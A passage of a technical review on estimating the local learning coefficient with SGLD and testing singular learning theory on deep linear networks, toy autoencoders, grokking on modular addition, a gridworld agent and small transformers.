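| a = nβ | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 459 | 275 | 63 |

Under the rule β = 1/log n, the three values of a correspond to about 36, 650 and 117,000 examples. The estimates range from 1.6 to 459, although the loss is the same throughout. The settings for the lowest estimate are realistic, because *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports a = 10 and γ = 300 for recent experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B.

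When γ is much larger than aμ in every direction, the estimate is close to a/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. It then measures flatness and, like other flatness measures, depends on the coordinates. For the loss (uv − 1)², λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but with a = 10 and γ = 300 the estimates are about 0.06 and 0.43. With a = 10,000 and γ = 1, both estimates are close to 1/2.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested this kind of invariance on small ReLU networks. They rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same up to sampling error. But a plain sampler would have needed extremely small steps, so they rescaled its steps in each layer by hand using the known factor. For an ordinary trained network, the right factors are not known in advance.

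The step size also distorts the estimate. Let h = aμ + γ. Each SGLD step multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − εh/2 and then adds noise. Over a long run, the variance settles at 1/(h(1 − εh/4)) instead of 1/h, and the sampler diverges if εh is 4 or more.

In the example with a = 10,000 and γ = 1, the steepest directions have h ≈ 10,000, so ε must stay below 0.0004 for the sampler to be stable. At ε = 0.0002 these directions contribute twice what they should, which raises the estimate from 459 to 509. This is closer to the true value of 500, but only because the error from the step size nearly cancels the original underestimate. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the sampler is stable but slow: after 10,000 steps the variance in the shallow directions has reached only a tenth of its final value, and the estimate is about 93.

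### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the largest networks for which anyone knows λ exactly. Lau and colleagues built 545 of them at random, in six size classes from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. Networks in the largest class had up to 40 hidden layers and widths up to 3,000. They reduced the rank of each weight matrix with probability 1/2. For each network they generated 100,000 or a million examples, ran SGLD for 10,000 or 50,000 steps with γ = 1, and averaged the loss over the last tenth of the run.

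In Lau and colleagues' plots, the estimates follow the exact values across all six classes, even when the sampler starts from weights found by stochastic gradient descent instead of the weights that generated the data. They plot the relative errors but don't give a summary number, and some runs diverged. Furman and Lau present the same experiment with the same settings and run counts, so the two papers count as one test.

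This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but the test was fairly easy. Unlike real labels, the labels contained no noise, so the gradient at w* was zero on every example and minibatches added almost no randomness nearby. Lau and colleagues based their tuning advice largely on experience with these same networks. They also compared each estimate with Aoyagi's global λ, which may be lower than the LLC at the optimum they tested.

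For the largest networks, the samples stayed near w* because the run was short, and the Gaussian pull, with γ = 1, had almost no influence. The step size times the number of steps is 0.001. In that time, the noise moves a weight by about 0.03 in a direction with no slope or curvature, while the pull would allow it to move by about 1.

Furman and Lau also checked SGLD against MALA, which uses the full dataset at every step. Their network had 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and 10 outputs, and they varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 examples. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵, and SGLD used minibatches of 32. The estimates agreed at every size, and SGLD was far faster on the large datasets. Using minibatches therefore had little effect on the estimates in this case, though again the labels had no noise. Both estimates could still be wrong, because nobody knows λ for this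 network, and two samplers that start from the same point with the same step size can miss the same directions.

### A benchmark of five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, made the test stricter by constructing optimal weights at which they could calculate the LLC itself and by adding noise to the labels. Some test points are the most degenerate optima of networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Others are generic optima, which are less degenerate on average. Calculating the LLC at a generic optimum requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited these tests to networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Each test used 100 random networks, a million examples, 50,000 steps and γ = 1.

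They compared SGLD with four variants. RMSPropSGLD divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient, which is called preconditioning. AdamSGLD adapts its steps to recent gradients, as the Adam optimiser does. SGHMC adds momentum, and SGNHT adds both momentum and a thermostat that adjusts the friction.

| Sampler | Most degenerate optima, 1 million parameters or more | Generic optima, small networks |
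|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Many runs diverge at the step sizes where the average error is near zero | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Best of the five, over a wide range of step sizes | Consistently too high |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Less accurate than the two adaptive samplers | Accurate |

Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they do on the quadratic loss at ε = 0.0002. The evidence is stronger for the two adaptive samplers, which stayed accurate over a wide range of step sizes and varied less from one network to the next.

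With the quadratic loss, the steepest directions limit the step size, so the sampler needs many steps to explore the shallow ones. This suggests why adapting the steps helps. If steep and shallow directions line up with individual weights, the sampler can take small steps in the steep directions and large steps in the shallow ones.

The advantage was unclear in the 100,000-parameter class and narrower at 100 million parameters than at 10 million. Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why the adaptive samplers overestimate at generic optima, and they could not check whether the same happens in large networks. A trained network may well be closer to a generic optimum than to the most degenerate one.

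They also measured how often a sampler puts two networks in the right order. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range, at least in the larger networks. These two samplers ordered networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate estimates, so a sampler that has not explored far enough to give the right value may still rank networks correctly.

RMSPropSGLD has the practical advantage that its failures are obvious. If the step size is too large, its estimates are orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count, and the loss shows large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without a clear warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested the samplers on a four-layer transformer, where they found that SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious sign of a problem.

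No theorem explains why estimating the local learning coefficient with SGLD works. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most in proportion to the distance from some point. The loss of a linear network with N weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than that whenever N is at least 2. For example, when the loss is w⁴, an SGLD step without noise multiplies w by 1 − 2εaw². If w² exceeds 1/(εa), the step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it, and the next step lands farther still. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider explaining what keeps the samples in a safe region a central open problem.

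### Weights that are not at a minimum

The estimator assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss. If it is not, the sampler drifts to weights with a lower loss, which reduces the estimate. On a quadratic loss with weak localization, the estimate falls by about a times the loss that training could still remove. If training could still remove 0.05 at a = 10,000, the estimate of 459 would become about −41.

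A negative estimate is easy to notice. A possible drop of 0.02 would instead leave an estimate of about 260, which looks reasonable but is wrong for a reason unrelated to λ.

Smaller steps or shorter runs limit the drift but leave shallow directions unexplored. A larger γ holds the samples in place but can obscure the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps with longer runs. In their ResNet18 experiments, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and report that these were rare.

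Furman and Lau avoided the problem in one experiment by replacing the labels with the network's own current outputs, which makes the current weights a global minimum. They followed deep linear networks through training in this way, and the estimate rose each time the training loss dropped to a new plateau, as the network learned a map of higher rank. With the labels replaced, however, the estimator measures the complexity of the function the network currently computes rather than the shape of the real loss around its weights.

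### What the temperature leaves out

Language models are unlikely to be at a minimum of the population loss, yet researchers often get stable, positive estimates of the local learning coefficient for them. Chen and Murfet suggest this happens because the estimate describes a simplified version of the data, and the weights may be close to a minimum for that version.

They break the distribution of text into patterns they call modes. The distribution can be written as a table of the probability of every continuation after every context, with more weight on common contexts. Singular value decomposition expresses this table as a sum of modes, each with its own strength. If two tokens only ever occur together, the strength of their mode is the square root of the pair's probability. Dropping all modes below some strength leaves a simplified distribution that keeps the common regularities of the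 text.

Their theorem compares two SGLD runs with identical noise, one on the real text and one on the simplified text. Suppose that simplifying the text changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B, everywhere the sampler goes. Then, with a constant step size and large enough samples, the two estimates very probably differ by at most about

aQA/(γ/a − M) + 2aB,

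where Q bounds the slope of the loss and M bounds its curvature. If A and B are small enough, the estimate cannot tell the two texts apart. A larger a weakens the bound, so rarer patterns can start to affect the estimate. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature acts as a setting for resolution.

The theorem requires aM to be less than γ, so with the Pythia settings the curvature must stay below 30. Chen and Murfet cite an estimate of 150 for the largest curvature of a trained ResNet with 270,000 parameters, and they found no figures for large transformers. The proof may also need larger minibatches than SGLD normally uses. Chen and Murfet argue that A and B should be small for rare patterns, but do not measure A or B.

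The requirement also means that, on a quadratic loss, the theorem applies only where the estimate is numerically wrong. If aμ is less than γ in every direction, the quadratic formula gives each direction less than half of its proper share, so the estimate is less than half of λ. But the idea behind the theorem does not depend on the theorem itself. In the quadratic formula, a direction starts to count at a curvature of γ/a, which falls as a rises.

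Researchers often choose a β at which the sampler behaves well instead of setting it to 1/log n. Watanabe's result still applies, because it holds for any constant multiple of 1/log n as n grows. But at a fixed n, the choice of multiple can change the estimate greatly, as the table for the quadratic loss shows.

### Which comparisons to trust

No test has shown that the estimate is numerically accurate for a nonlinear network of practical size, so it is unsafe to put an estimate into the error formula λ/n or use it to calculate the sample size at which one solution replaces another. Comparing estimates with one another requires less numerical accuracy.

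Comparisons are safest between training runs or checkpoints of one architecture on the same data, with the same a, γ, step size and number of steps, and with a flat loss in every run. The ResNet18 comparisons by Lau and colleagues nearly meet this standard, and the ordering results of Hitchcock and Hoogland give them some support.

Estimates made with identical settings can still rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose one network has 100 directions of curvature 1 and another has 900 directions of curvature 0.001, with all other directions flat. Their true coefficients are 50 and 450. With γ = 1 and a = 100, the estimates are about 50 and 41, so the simpler network appears more complex. At a = 10,000 they are about 50 and 409. An ordering is more trustworthy if it holds over a wide range of a and γ.

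Comparisons between networks of different sizes are less reliable, because larger networks usually need smaller steps and longer runs. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable if the papers use different values of a or γ. Even within one architecture, a training method that changes the scale of the weights can change the estimate without changing λ, as in the (uv − 1)² example.

A better estimator would need localization that does not depend on the scale of the weights or the length of the run, and it would need to separate the rise in loss around w* from any drop caused by further training. Until one exists, researchers can at least report the estimate at several values of a. The estimate should stay roughly constant across these values if a single λ describes the loss at the scales the sampler reaches. If it keeps climbing, no single estimate can be taken as λ.

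New estimators also need harder tests than deep linear networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives a formula for λ in two-layer networks with a squaring activation. For K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, λ is K(d + p − 1)/2 at a typical solution, if K is not too large. This is only K/2 below half the parameter count, so the formula would test an estimator on a nonlinear network but not on a strongly degenerate one. The nine-unit tanh network with a target of zero, whose exact λ is 1.5, is a harder test. Its Hessian vanishes when all the weights are zero, so an estimator that uses only curvature would return 0 there.

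## Controlled experiments with small networks

Researchers cannot list the competing solutions for most trained networks, so they cannot use the free energy formula to predict the sample size at which the posterior switches from one solution to another. In some small artificial problems, they can work out solutions from the loss function and then check whether the posterior, or a training run, moves between them as the formula predicts.

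### Pentagons and hexagons in a toy autoencoder

The most exact test comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their model is a tiny autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had introduced it to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. Here six inputs pass through two hidden dimensions:

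f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, and b has six biases, so there are 18 parameters. In each example, one input is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. Each column of W represents one input as a vector in the plane. When two vectors point in similar directions, a nonzero value for one input also produces some output for the other, unless a negative bias suppresses it.

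Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons of arrows are critical points of the population loss, where its slope is zero. In the hexagon, all six inputs have an arrow. The only free direction is a rotation of the whole figure, so λ is 17/2. In the pentagon, the network does not reconstruct the sixth input. That input's arrow and bias can vary without effect as long as its output stays at zero, and these three extra free parameters reduce λ to 7. In a variant of the pentagon, the sixth output has a positive bias of 1/12, the average value of the sixth input. This bias lowers the loss slightly, but the three parameters are no longer free.

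| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | LLC estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with positive sixth bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

With these values, the pentagon and the hexagon have equal free energy when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75.

The constant 2.75 comes from the standard Gaussian prior, which penalises the hexagon for its longer arrows and larger biases. The solution is n = 601.

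To test this figure, Chen and colleagues sampled the ordinary posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, an accurate method that is practical for a model this small. They used ten datasets at each sample size and sorted the posterior samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

The formula also implies that the pentagon with a positive sixth bias should never be the most probable solution, because it would overtake the plain pentagon only near 1,600 examples, when the hexagon already dominates both. It remained a small minority in the samples. Smaller versions of the model also agreed with the theory. With four inputs, the square has zero loss and dominated at every number of examples. With five inputs, the pentagon replaced the square as the number of examples grew.

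This is a successful prediction of a numerical value. Chen and colleagues calculated the value from only the loss function and the prior, and fitted nothing to the posterior samples, so it counts as a prediction whether they did the calculation or the sampling first.

However, the match is less secure than it appears. Without the constant, the predicted switch would be at about 445. Chen and colleagues include only the prior density at each solution in the constant. They leave out other terms of the same order, such as the curvature in the constrained directions and the extent of the free ones, so the agreement depends on these terms roughly cancelling.

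The printed definitions also leave a factor of two unresolved. The likelihood in the paper uses half the squared error, while the losses in the table are the full squared error. If the sampler used the printed likelihood, the formula would predict a switch near 1,300 examples, which is outside the observed range.

The test also covers a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, many posterior samples were not close to any known polygon. At 4,000, the sampling chains mostly stayed in whichever solution they reached first, so the counts for each solution no longer reflected the posterior.

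The last column of the table gives the estimates we would have to rely on if the exact coefficients were unknown. Chen and colleagues obtained them with SGLD, after choosing step sizes by hand and discarding chains that escaped to a lower loss. The estimate of 9.9 must be wrong, because λ cannot exceed half the parameter count, which is 9 here. With the estimates for the pentagon and the hexagon, the formula gives a switch at about 540 examples. Changing the difference between these two estimates by one standard deviation in either direction gives a range from about 210 to about 920. The standard deviations are for single chains, and averaging several chains narrows the range. Even so, in this 18-parameter network, an error of one unit in λ can move the switch by hundreds of examples.

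### Training runs on the same network

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started 30 runs near a square to make transitions easier to see, but most showed none. They started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior given 100 examples.

The loss often stayed flat near one polygon and then dropped quickly to the level of another. The LLC estimate rose in steps, one at each drop. Only the direction of these changes is reliable, because some estimates at the most degenerate squares were negative.

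The training runs reached many of the same solutions as the posterior, but their moves between solutions did not follow the posterior probabilities. No run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable at 1,000 examples. Some runs moved from the plain pentagon to the one with a positive sixth bias, although the formula still makes the plain pentagon about 30 times as probable at that sample size.

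Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. For every transition seen in training, there should be some sample size at which the posterior switches between the same two solutions. If we ignore the constants, this is true whenever the loss falls and λ rises, because the two free energies must then cross at some sample size. The hypothesis therefore predicts the direction of the change in λ but not when a training run will make the transition. The observed transitions fit the hypothesis, except that the analysis was inconclusive for two transitions between highly degenerate squares, where the crossing would come at a very small sample size.

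### Modular addition and the size of λ

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers smaller than a prime p and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. The network trains on only some of the p² possible pairs. It may first memorise the training answers and learn the general rule much later, so test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy is perfect. This delayed jump is called grokking.

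For grokking, the theory predicts that λ will change in the opposite direction from the polygon experiment. The memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the loss terms in their free energies are nearly equal. The posterior should then favour the solution with the lower λ. If training also tends towards that solution, λ should fall during grokking.

Participants in a hackathon made the first measurements of this kind in October 2023, on networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons. In networks that had learned the rule, the LLC estimate grew almost exactly in proportion to p, consistent with their theoretical argument. Each network had learned at least four circuits, which are groups of weights that each perform the addition using one frequency, but the slope was only about twice the value the participants had calculated for a single circuit. They suggested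 afterwards that the sampler was exploring solutions that need only two circuits.

For comparison, they trained similar networks on random tables of answers, which a network can only memorise. The estimates for these networks grew roughly with p², again as predicted, although the fit worsened above p = 25. The estimates thus matched two predicted growth rates and were higher for memorising networks than for generalising ones, but they did not match the numerical value predicted for the generalising networks.

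Cullen and colleagues later applied their formula for networks with a squaring activation to this task. Doubling a hidden unit's 2p incoming weights and dividing its p outgoing weights by four changes nothing, so each of the K units contributes 3p − 1 independent directions. If the units are in general position, this gives

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For memorising, they assume that the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second layer learns. In that case λ is at most pK/2.

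These formulas do not support the claim that grokking leads to a lower λ. In the main experiment, where p is 53 and K is 1,024, the formula for the generalising solution gives a λ of 80,896, while the upper bound for memorising is 27,136. The generalising value falls below that bound only if the network effectively uses fewer than 344 of its 1,024 units. Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions that use fewer units, but do not show that their trained networks do. The formulas also describe different models, because one lets both layers vary and the other lets only the second vary.

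The value of 80,896 is too high in any case. The complete addition table for p = 53 has 53² input pairs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 outputs in total. Where the network's outputs depend smoothly on the weights with constant rank, λ cannot exceed half that number, about 74,400. The formula assumes that any change in the quadratic functions the network computes would change its outputs on the data. Modular addition has too few distinct inputs for this to hold. For example, adding a constant to a unit's weights for the first number and subtracting it from those for the second never changes an output.

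Cullen and colleagues tested whether the final estimate grows linearly with p and with K, and it did. They did not test the absolute values, because they had found that the estimates varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler settings. The linear growth is weak evidence for the formula, because half the parameter count, 3pK/2, also grows linearly with p and with K.

The result for width also differs from the hackathon's. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimates grew in proportion to K, while in the hackathon wider networks had only slightly higher estimates. The two groups used different activation functions and sampler settings, and nobody has determined which difference is responsible.

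### What happens to the estimate during grokking

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC estimate through training in 100 runs with different random seeds, computing it from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak while the networks were memorising, then fell as accuracy on unseen questions climbed. Training accuracy barely changed during the fall. The pattern held when they varied p, the network width, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The hackathon participants had already seen the estimate follow the test loss, so the relationship was not a new prediction.

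The fall is in the predicted direction, but λ may not be the only explanation for it. The baseline settings were nβ = 30 and γ = 5. On a quadratic loss whose curvatures are mostly far below 1/6, these settings make the estimate about three times the sum of the curvatures.

Cullen and colleagues measured this sum separately, as the trace of the Hessian, and found that it rose and fell with the LLC estimate until the end of grokking. During the transition, therefore, the LLC estimate provided little information beyond ordinary curvature.

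Afterwards the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while sharpening the directions that still mattered. This is consistent with the quadratic formula, in which a very steep direction adds a lot to the trace but at most 1/2 to the estimate.

They also found that higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak of the LLC estimate. Because the learning rate affected both, their correlation does not show that avoiding regions with a high λ causes faster generalisation.

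### An attempt to predict the delay

The theory predicts which solution the posterior should favour, but not how long training takes to find it. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to model this time by analogy with the Arrhenius law from chemistry, under which a reaction slows exponentially as its energy barrier rises. If the analogy holds, the logarithm of the time between memorising and generalising should depend linearly on the change in free energy.

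Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on modular addition with p = 53, of which 168 grokked. Among those 168, networks with a larger drop in free energy tended to have a shorter grokking delay, but the relationship was weak. The analysis also excludes networks that had not grokked by the end of training, which would include the slowest cases.

A second test used 60 runs of the polygon autoencoder. The fitted line sloped the other way, and the direction of the slope changed with the method for detecting transitions. Lakkapragada judged this result inconclusive.

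The hypothesis does not follow from singular learning theory, so these results are not evidence for or against the theory. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier, not on the energy difference between the start and the end. Two solutions that differ greatly in free energy can have either a low or a high barrier between them. Lakkapragada says the main thing missing is a way to estimate the barrier. The printed formula also has a sign problem, because with a positive temperature factor it implies a rising line, but Lakkapragada counts a falling line as support.

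### Estimates in simpler families of models

Lakkapragada also measured how the LLC estimate changes with the difficulty of a problem. The closest match with theory came from two-matrix linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. When the hidden width and the true rank are both r, the theoretical value is λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r and −0.429r², so both coefficients were 13 to 14 per cent too low. The test confirms the shape of a formula that was already known and, approximately, its values. But these networks have no surplus width, so the test does not cover strong degeneracy.

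The second family consisted of polynomials of degree d, fitted to 500 points. This model is regular, so λ is half the number of coefficients, (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval.

Tiny curvature is a more likely cause than the one Lakkapragada proposes. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of x²⁰ is about 0.00000005, so the loss hardly depends on the coefficient of x¹⁰, and the sampler gives that direction almost no weight. From degree 500 upwards, a second cause is that 500 points no longer determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada's explanation is that a narrow interval makes different polynomials equal and so creates singularities. This cannot be right, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points and so cannot be equal across an interval.

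In a third family, of ReLU autoencoders, Lakkapragada increased the dimension of the data and the width of the narrowest layer together. The estimates followed a straight line almost perfectly. No theory had predicted this, and Lakkapragada calls the result peculiar for such a singular model. But each extra unit in the narrowest layer adds 257 parameters, so the parameter count also grows linearly.

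A further trial, which Lakkapragada mentions only in a footnote, compared two models of a sine-wave problem. A wide ReLU network, meant to represent memorising, had a lower LLC estimate than a Fourier regression, meant to represent generalising. So when two models have different architectures, the one with the lower LLC is not necessarily the one that generalises.

### From prediction error to regret

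Reinforcement learning needs a different posterior, because an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret. The regret G(w) is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the policy with parameters w. The generalised posterior gives each w the weight

exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w),

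where φ is the prior and G_n estimates the regret from n recorded episodes.

Earlier versions of the agent may have produced those episodes. To correct for this, the estimate multiplies the shortfall in each episode by the ratio of the episode's probability under policy w to its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the ratio depends only on how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions.

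The main theorem then has the same form as Watanabe's, and its proof extends his to episodes that are independent but come from different policies. The free energy near a suitable minimum w* is nG_n(w*) + λ log n plus smaller terms, where λ now describes the volume of parameters with nearly minimal regret. The posterior can therefore switch from a simple policy with high regret to a more complex one with lower regret.

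The theorem requires that no episode can have a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments satisfy this condition if the model contains an optimal policy. A slot machine that pays 10 one time in ten violates it, because its expected return is 1 but a winning pull returns 10. At suboptimal solutions, including the training plateaus of interest, one must also check a separate variance condition.

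Regret also has no natural unit. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the likelihood fixes the scale of the loss. Here, multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the task unchanged but makes the regret gap ten times larger, so the switch happens earlier. The theory can predict a numerical value only after someone chooses a reward scale.

### A mouse, some cheese and three policies

The experiments in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* use a small grid in which a simulated mouse must reach a piece of cheese. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. The agent is a convolutional network trained by a basic policy gradient method. The environment has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly at every stage.

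The researchers predicted from the theory that regret should stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC should rise at each drop. Others had already seen such plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the second prediction was more specific. Both predictions concern the direction of change, and the researchers did not calculate λ for any of the policies beforehand.

The agents typically passed through three phases. The table gives the LLC estimates for 25 agents trained with the settings most likely to produce all three.

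| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Second | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Third | Heads directly for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell and the estimate rose at both transitions, as predicted. An agent whose training stopped in the second phase would head for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

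Sampling error could have contributed to the rise in the estimates. Agents in the early phases can improve the most, so any drift of the sampler towards lower regret would reduce their estimates most. The researchers chose settings to limit this drift, and the differences between the phases are large, but an independent value of λ for even one of the policies would make the ordering more convincing.

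Within the third phase, the LLC estimate gradually fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as a shift to simpler representations of the same behaviour. The LLC estimate also changed after measured performance had settled in the later part of the grokking runs.

The training settings also affected which phases agents went through. When future rewards were discounted less and the cheese was often away from the corner, agents went straight from the first phase to the third. This is consistent with the free energy formula, since an intermediate solution may never have the lowest free energy. However, the researchers did not use the formula to predict which settings would cause the skip.

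They could describe the timing of the first transition accurately without λ. Let α be the share of episodes in which the cheese can be anywhere, and let h = 1/(1 − discount factor), which measures how far ahead the agent values rewards. The number of training steps before the second phase was close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1h,

with errors of at most 9.1 per cent. The researchers fitted this formula to completed runs, and none of its coefficients comes from the free energy.

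## Measurements taken during the training of transformers and image models

To study larger networks, researchers save the weights at intervals during ordinary training and run the sampler at each checkpoint, which gives a curve of LLC estimates over time. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the neighbourhood of such a checkpoint its "local Bayesian model". The true LLC is unknown at every checkpoint, so researchers check whether the estimate changes when something else about the network does.

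### Stages in the training of two transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the training of two small transformers, networks that predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. The first is a language model (LM) with two layers and about 3 million parameters. The second (LR) has about 50,000 parameters and performs in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains example inputs and outputs from a different linear function, which the network must infer to predict the output for a new input. This ability to learn from examples in the input is called in-context learning.

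They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off. By analogy with the Bayesian theory, a plateau would be a period in which the posterior stays on one solution, and the change between two plateaus would be a move to another solution. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the size of the slope reached a local minimum below a chosen threshold. This gave five stages for each network, and they then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure during each one.

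| Stage | Training steps | LLC estimate | Changes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Predicts from the current token, using the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
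| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Rises | Predicts about zero whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Falls | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |

Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model reads. The heads in the table are attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head helps predict "Dursley" by looking back at the first occurrence. Hoogland and colleagues found no matching change in the fifth stage of either network.

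Some of the matches are close. Removing position information from the language model had almost no effect on the loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, when it began to raise the loss. The induction circuit matches the stages less closely, because the heads that later form it start to work together in LM2 and their attention patterns develop through LM3 and LM4.

Hoogland and colleagues chose the boundaries before they looked for changes, but they chose different metrics for each network. Networks change continually during training, so a long enough list of metrics would probably show a change in almost any interval. A fair control would also count the changes at randomly placed boundaries. The repeat runs are better evidence that the stages are real features of training, since LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs of the language model and all five stages appeared in each of five regression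 runs. These repeats confirm the shape of the curve but not that it follows λ.

The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the threshold and the use of logarithmic time. Boundaries at peaks and troughs are the most robust, because the slope there is zero on any time scale. Between LM1 and LM2, and between LR3 and LR4, the estimate levels off and then continues in the same direction, and its slope may not reach zero. Switching from ordinary to logarithmic time multiplies the slope by the training time, which can shift or remove such a boundary.

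In the theory's standard transition, the loss falls and λ rises. Five of the eight stages in the table fit this pattern, but the LLC estimate fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. The regression network was still improving on typical sequences during LR3 and LR4, so its loss and LLC estimate fell together. If λ itself also fell, both main terms of the free energy decreased, and the later solution should have been more probable at every sample size. The tradeoff between loss and complexity then cannot explain why the network reached that solution later. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the vanishing normalisation weights make the output insensitive to many other parameters, which would account for part of the fall. They have no clear explanation for LM3 and describe a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

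For the regression network, they also compared the LLC estimate with the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Curvature rose with the estimate early in LR2 but began to fall at about step 20,000, while the estimate was still rising, so the estimate contains information that these curvature measures do not. Curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries, and the ordinary loss curve clearly shows two. However, the comparison treats the LLC boundaries as correct, so it cannot establish which measure is better.

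### Checkpoints that are not minima

Most checkpoints are not local minima of the population loss, so the sampler can drift to parameters with lower loss, making the estimate too low. This error tends to be largest early in training, when there is usually the most loss left to remove, and to shrink later. The estimate can therefore rise during training even if the network's complexity stays the same.

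Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by using strong localization, but stable estimates can still be wrong. They suggest that the sampler may be measuring the LLC of a different loss function, for which the current weights are at equilibrium. The loss on Chen and Murfet's simplified data distribution is one candidate, but nobody has confirmed this for these networks.

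Unfinished training affected the LLC estimates in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026), which studies physics-informed networks trained to solve a heat equation without being given its solution. Their loss measures how much the network's output violates the equation at random points in space and time. The estimates were low early in training, which Barajas-Solano attributes to the sampler finding weights better than the checkpoint's, and then settled at about 9.5. The final value was nearly the same for three batch sizes, two learning rates and different random seeds.

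This is far below half the parameter count, whether that count is the 20,601 stated in the paper or the 2,751 in the network it describes, which has two hidden layers of 50 units. Different regions can have the same learning coefficient, so Barajas-Solano's conclusion that every run reached the same very flat region does not follow.

The sampler settings may also explain the agreement. Barajas-Solano estimated the LLC as if violations of the equation had a standard deviation of 1, but those of a trained network are typically about 0.004. With 256 evaluation points and β = 1/log n, an estimate of 9.5 means that the sampled weights had an average loss of about 0.41, roughly 22,000 times the loss of one trained network (0.0000185). Sampling at losses this high could easily miss differences between the trained networks. A standard deviation of 0.1 gave slightly higher estimates, and 0.01 often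 gave negative ones.

Two of the networks had similar losses and LLC estimates but made noticeably different predictions for times beyond the training period. This is consistent with the theory, because λ depends on the distribution of the training data and does not measure behaviour outside it.

### Estimates for single attention heads

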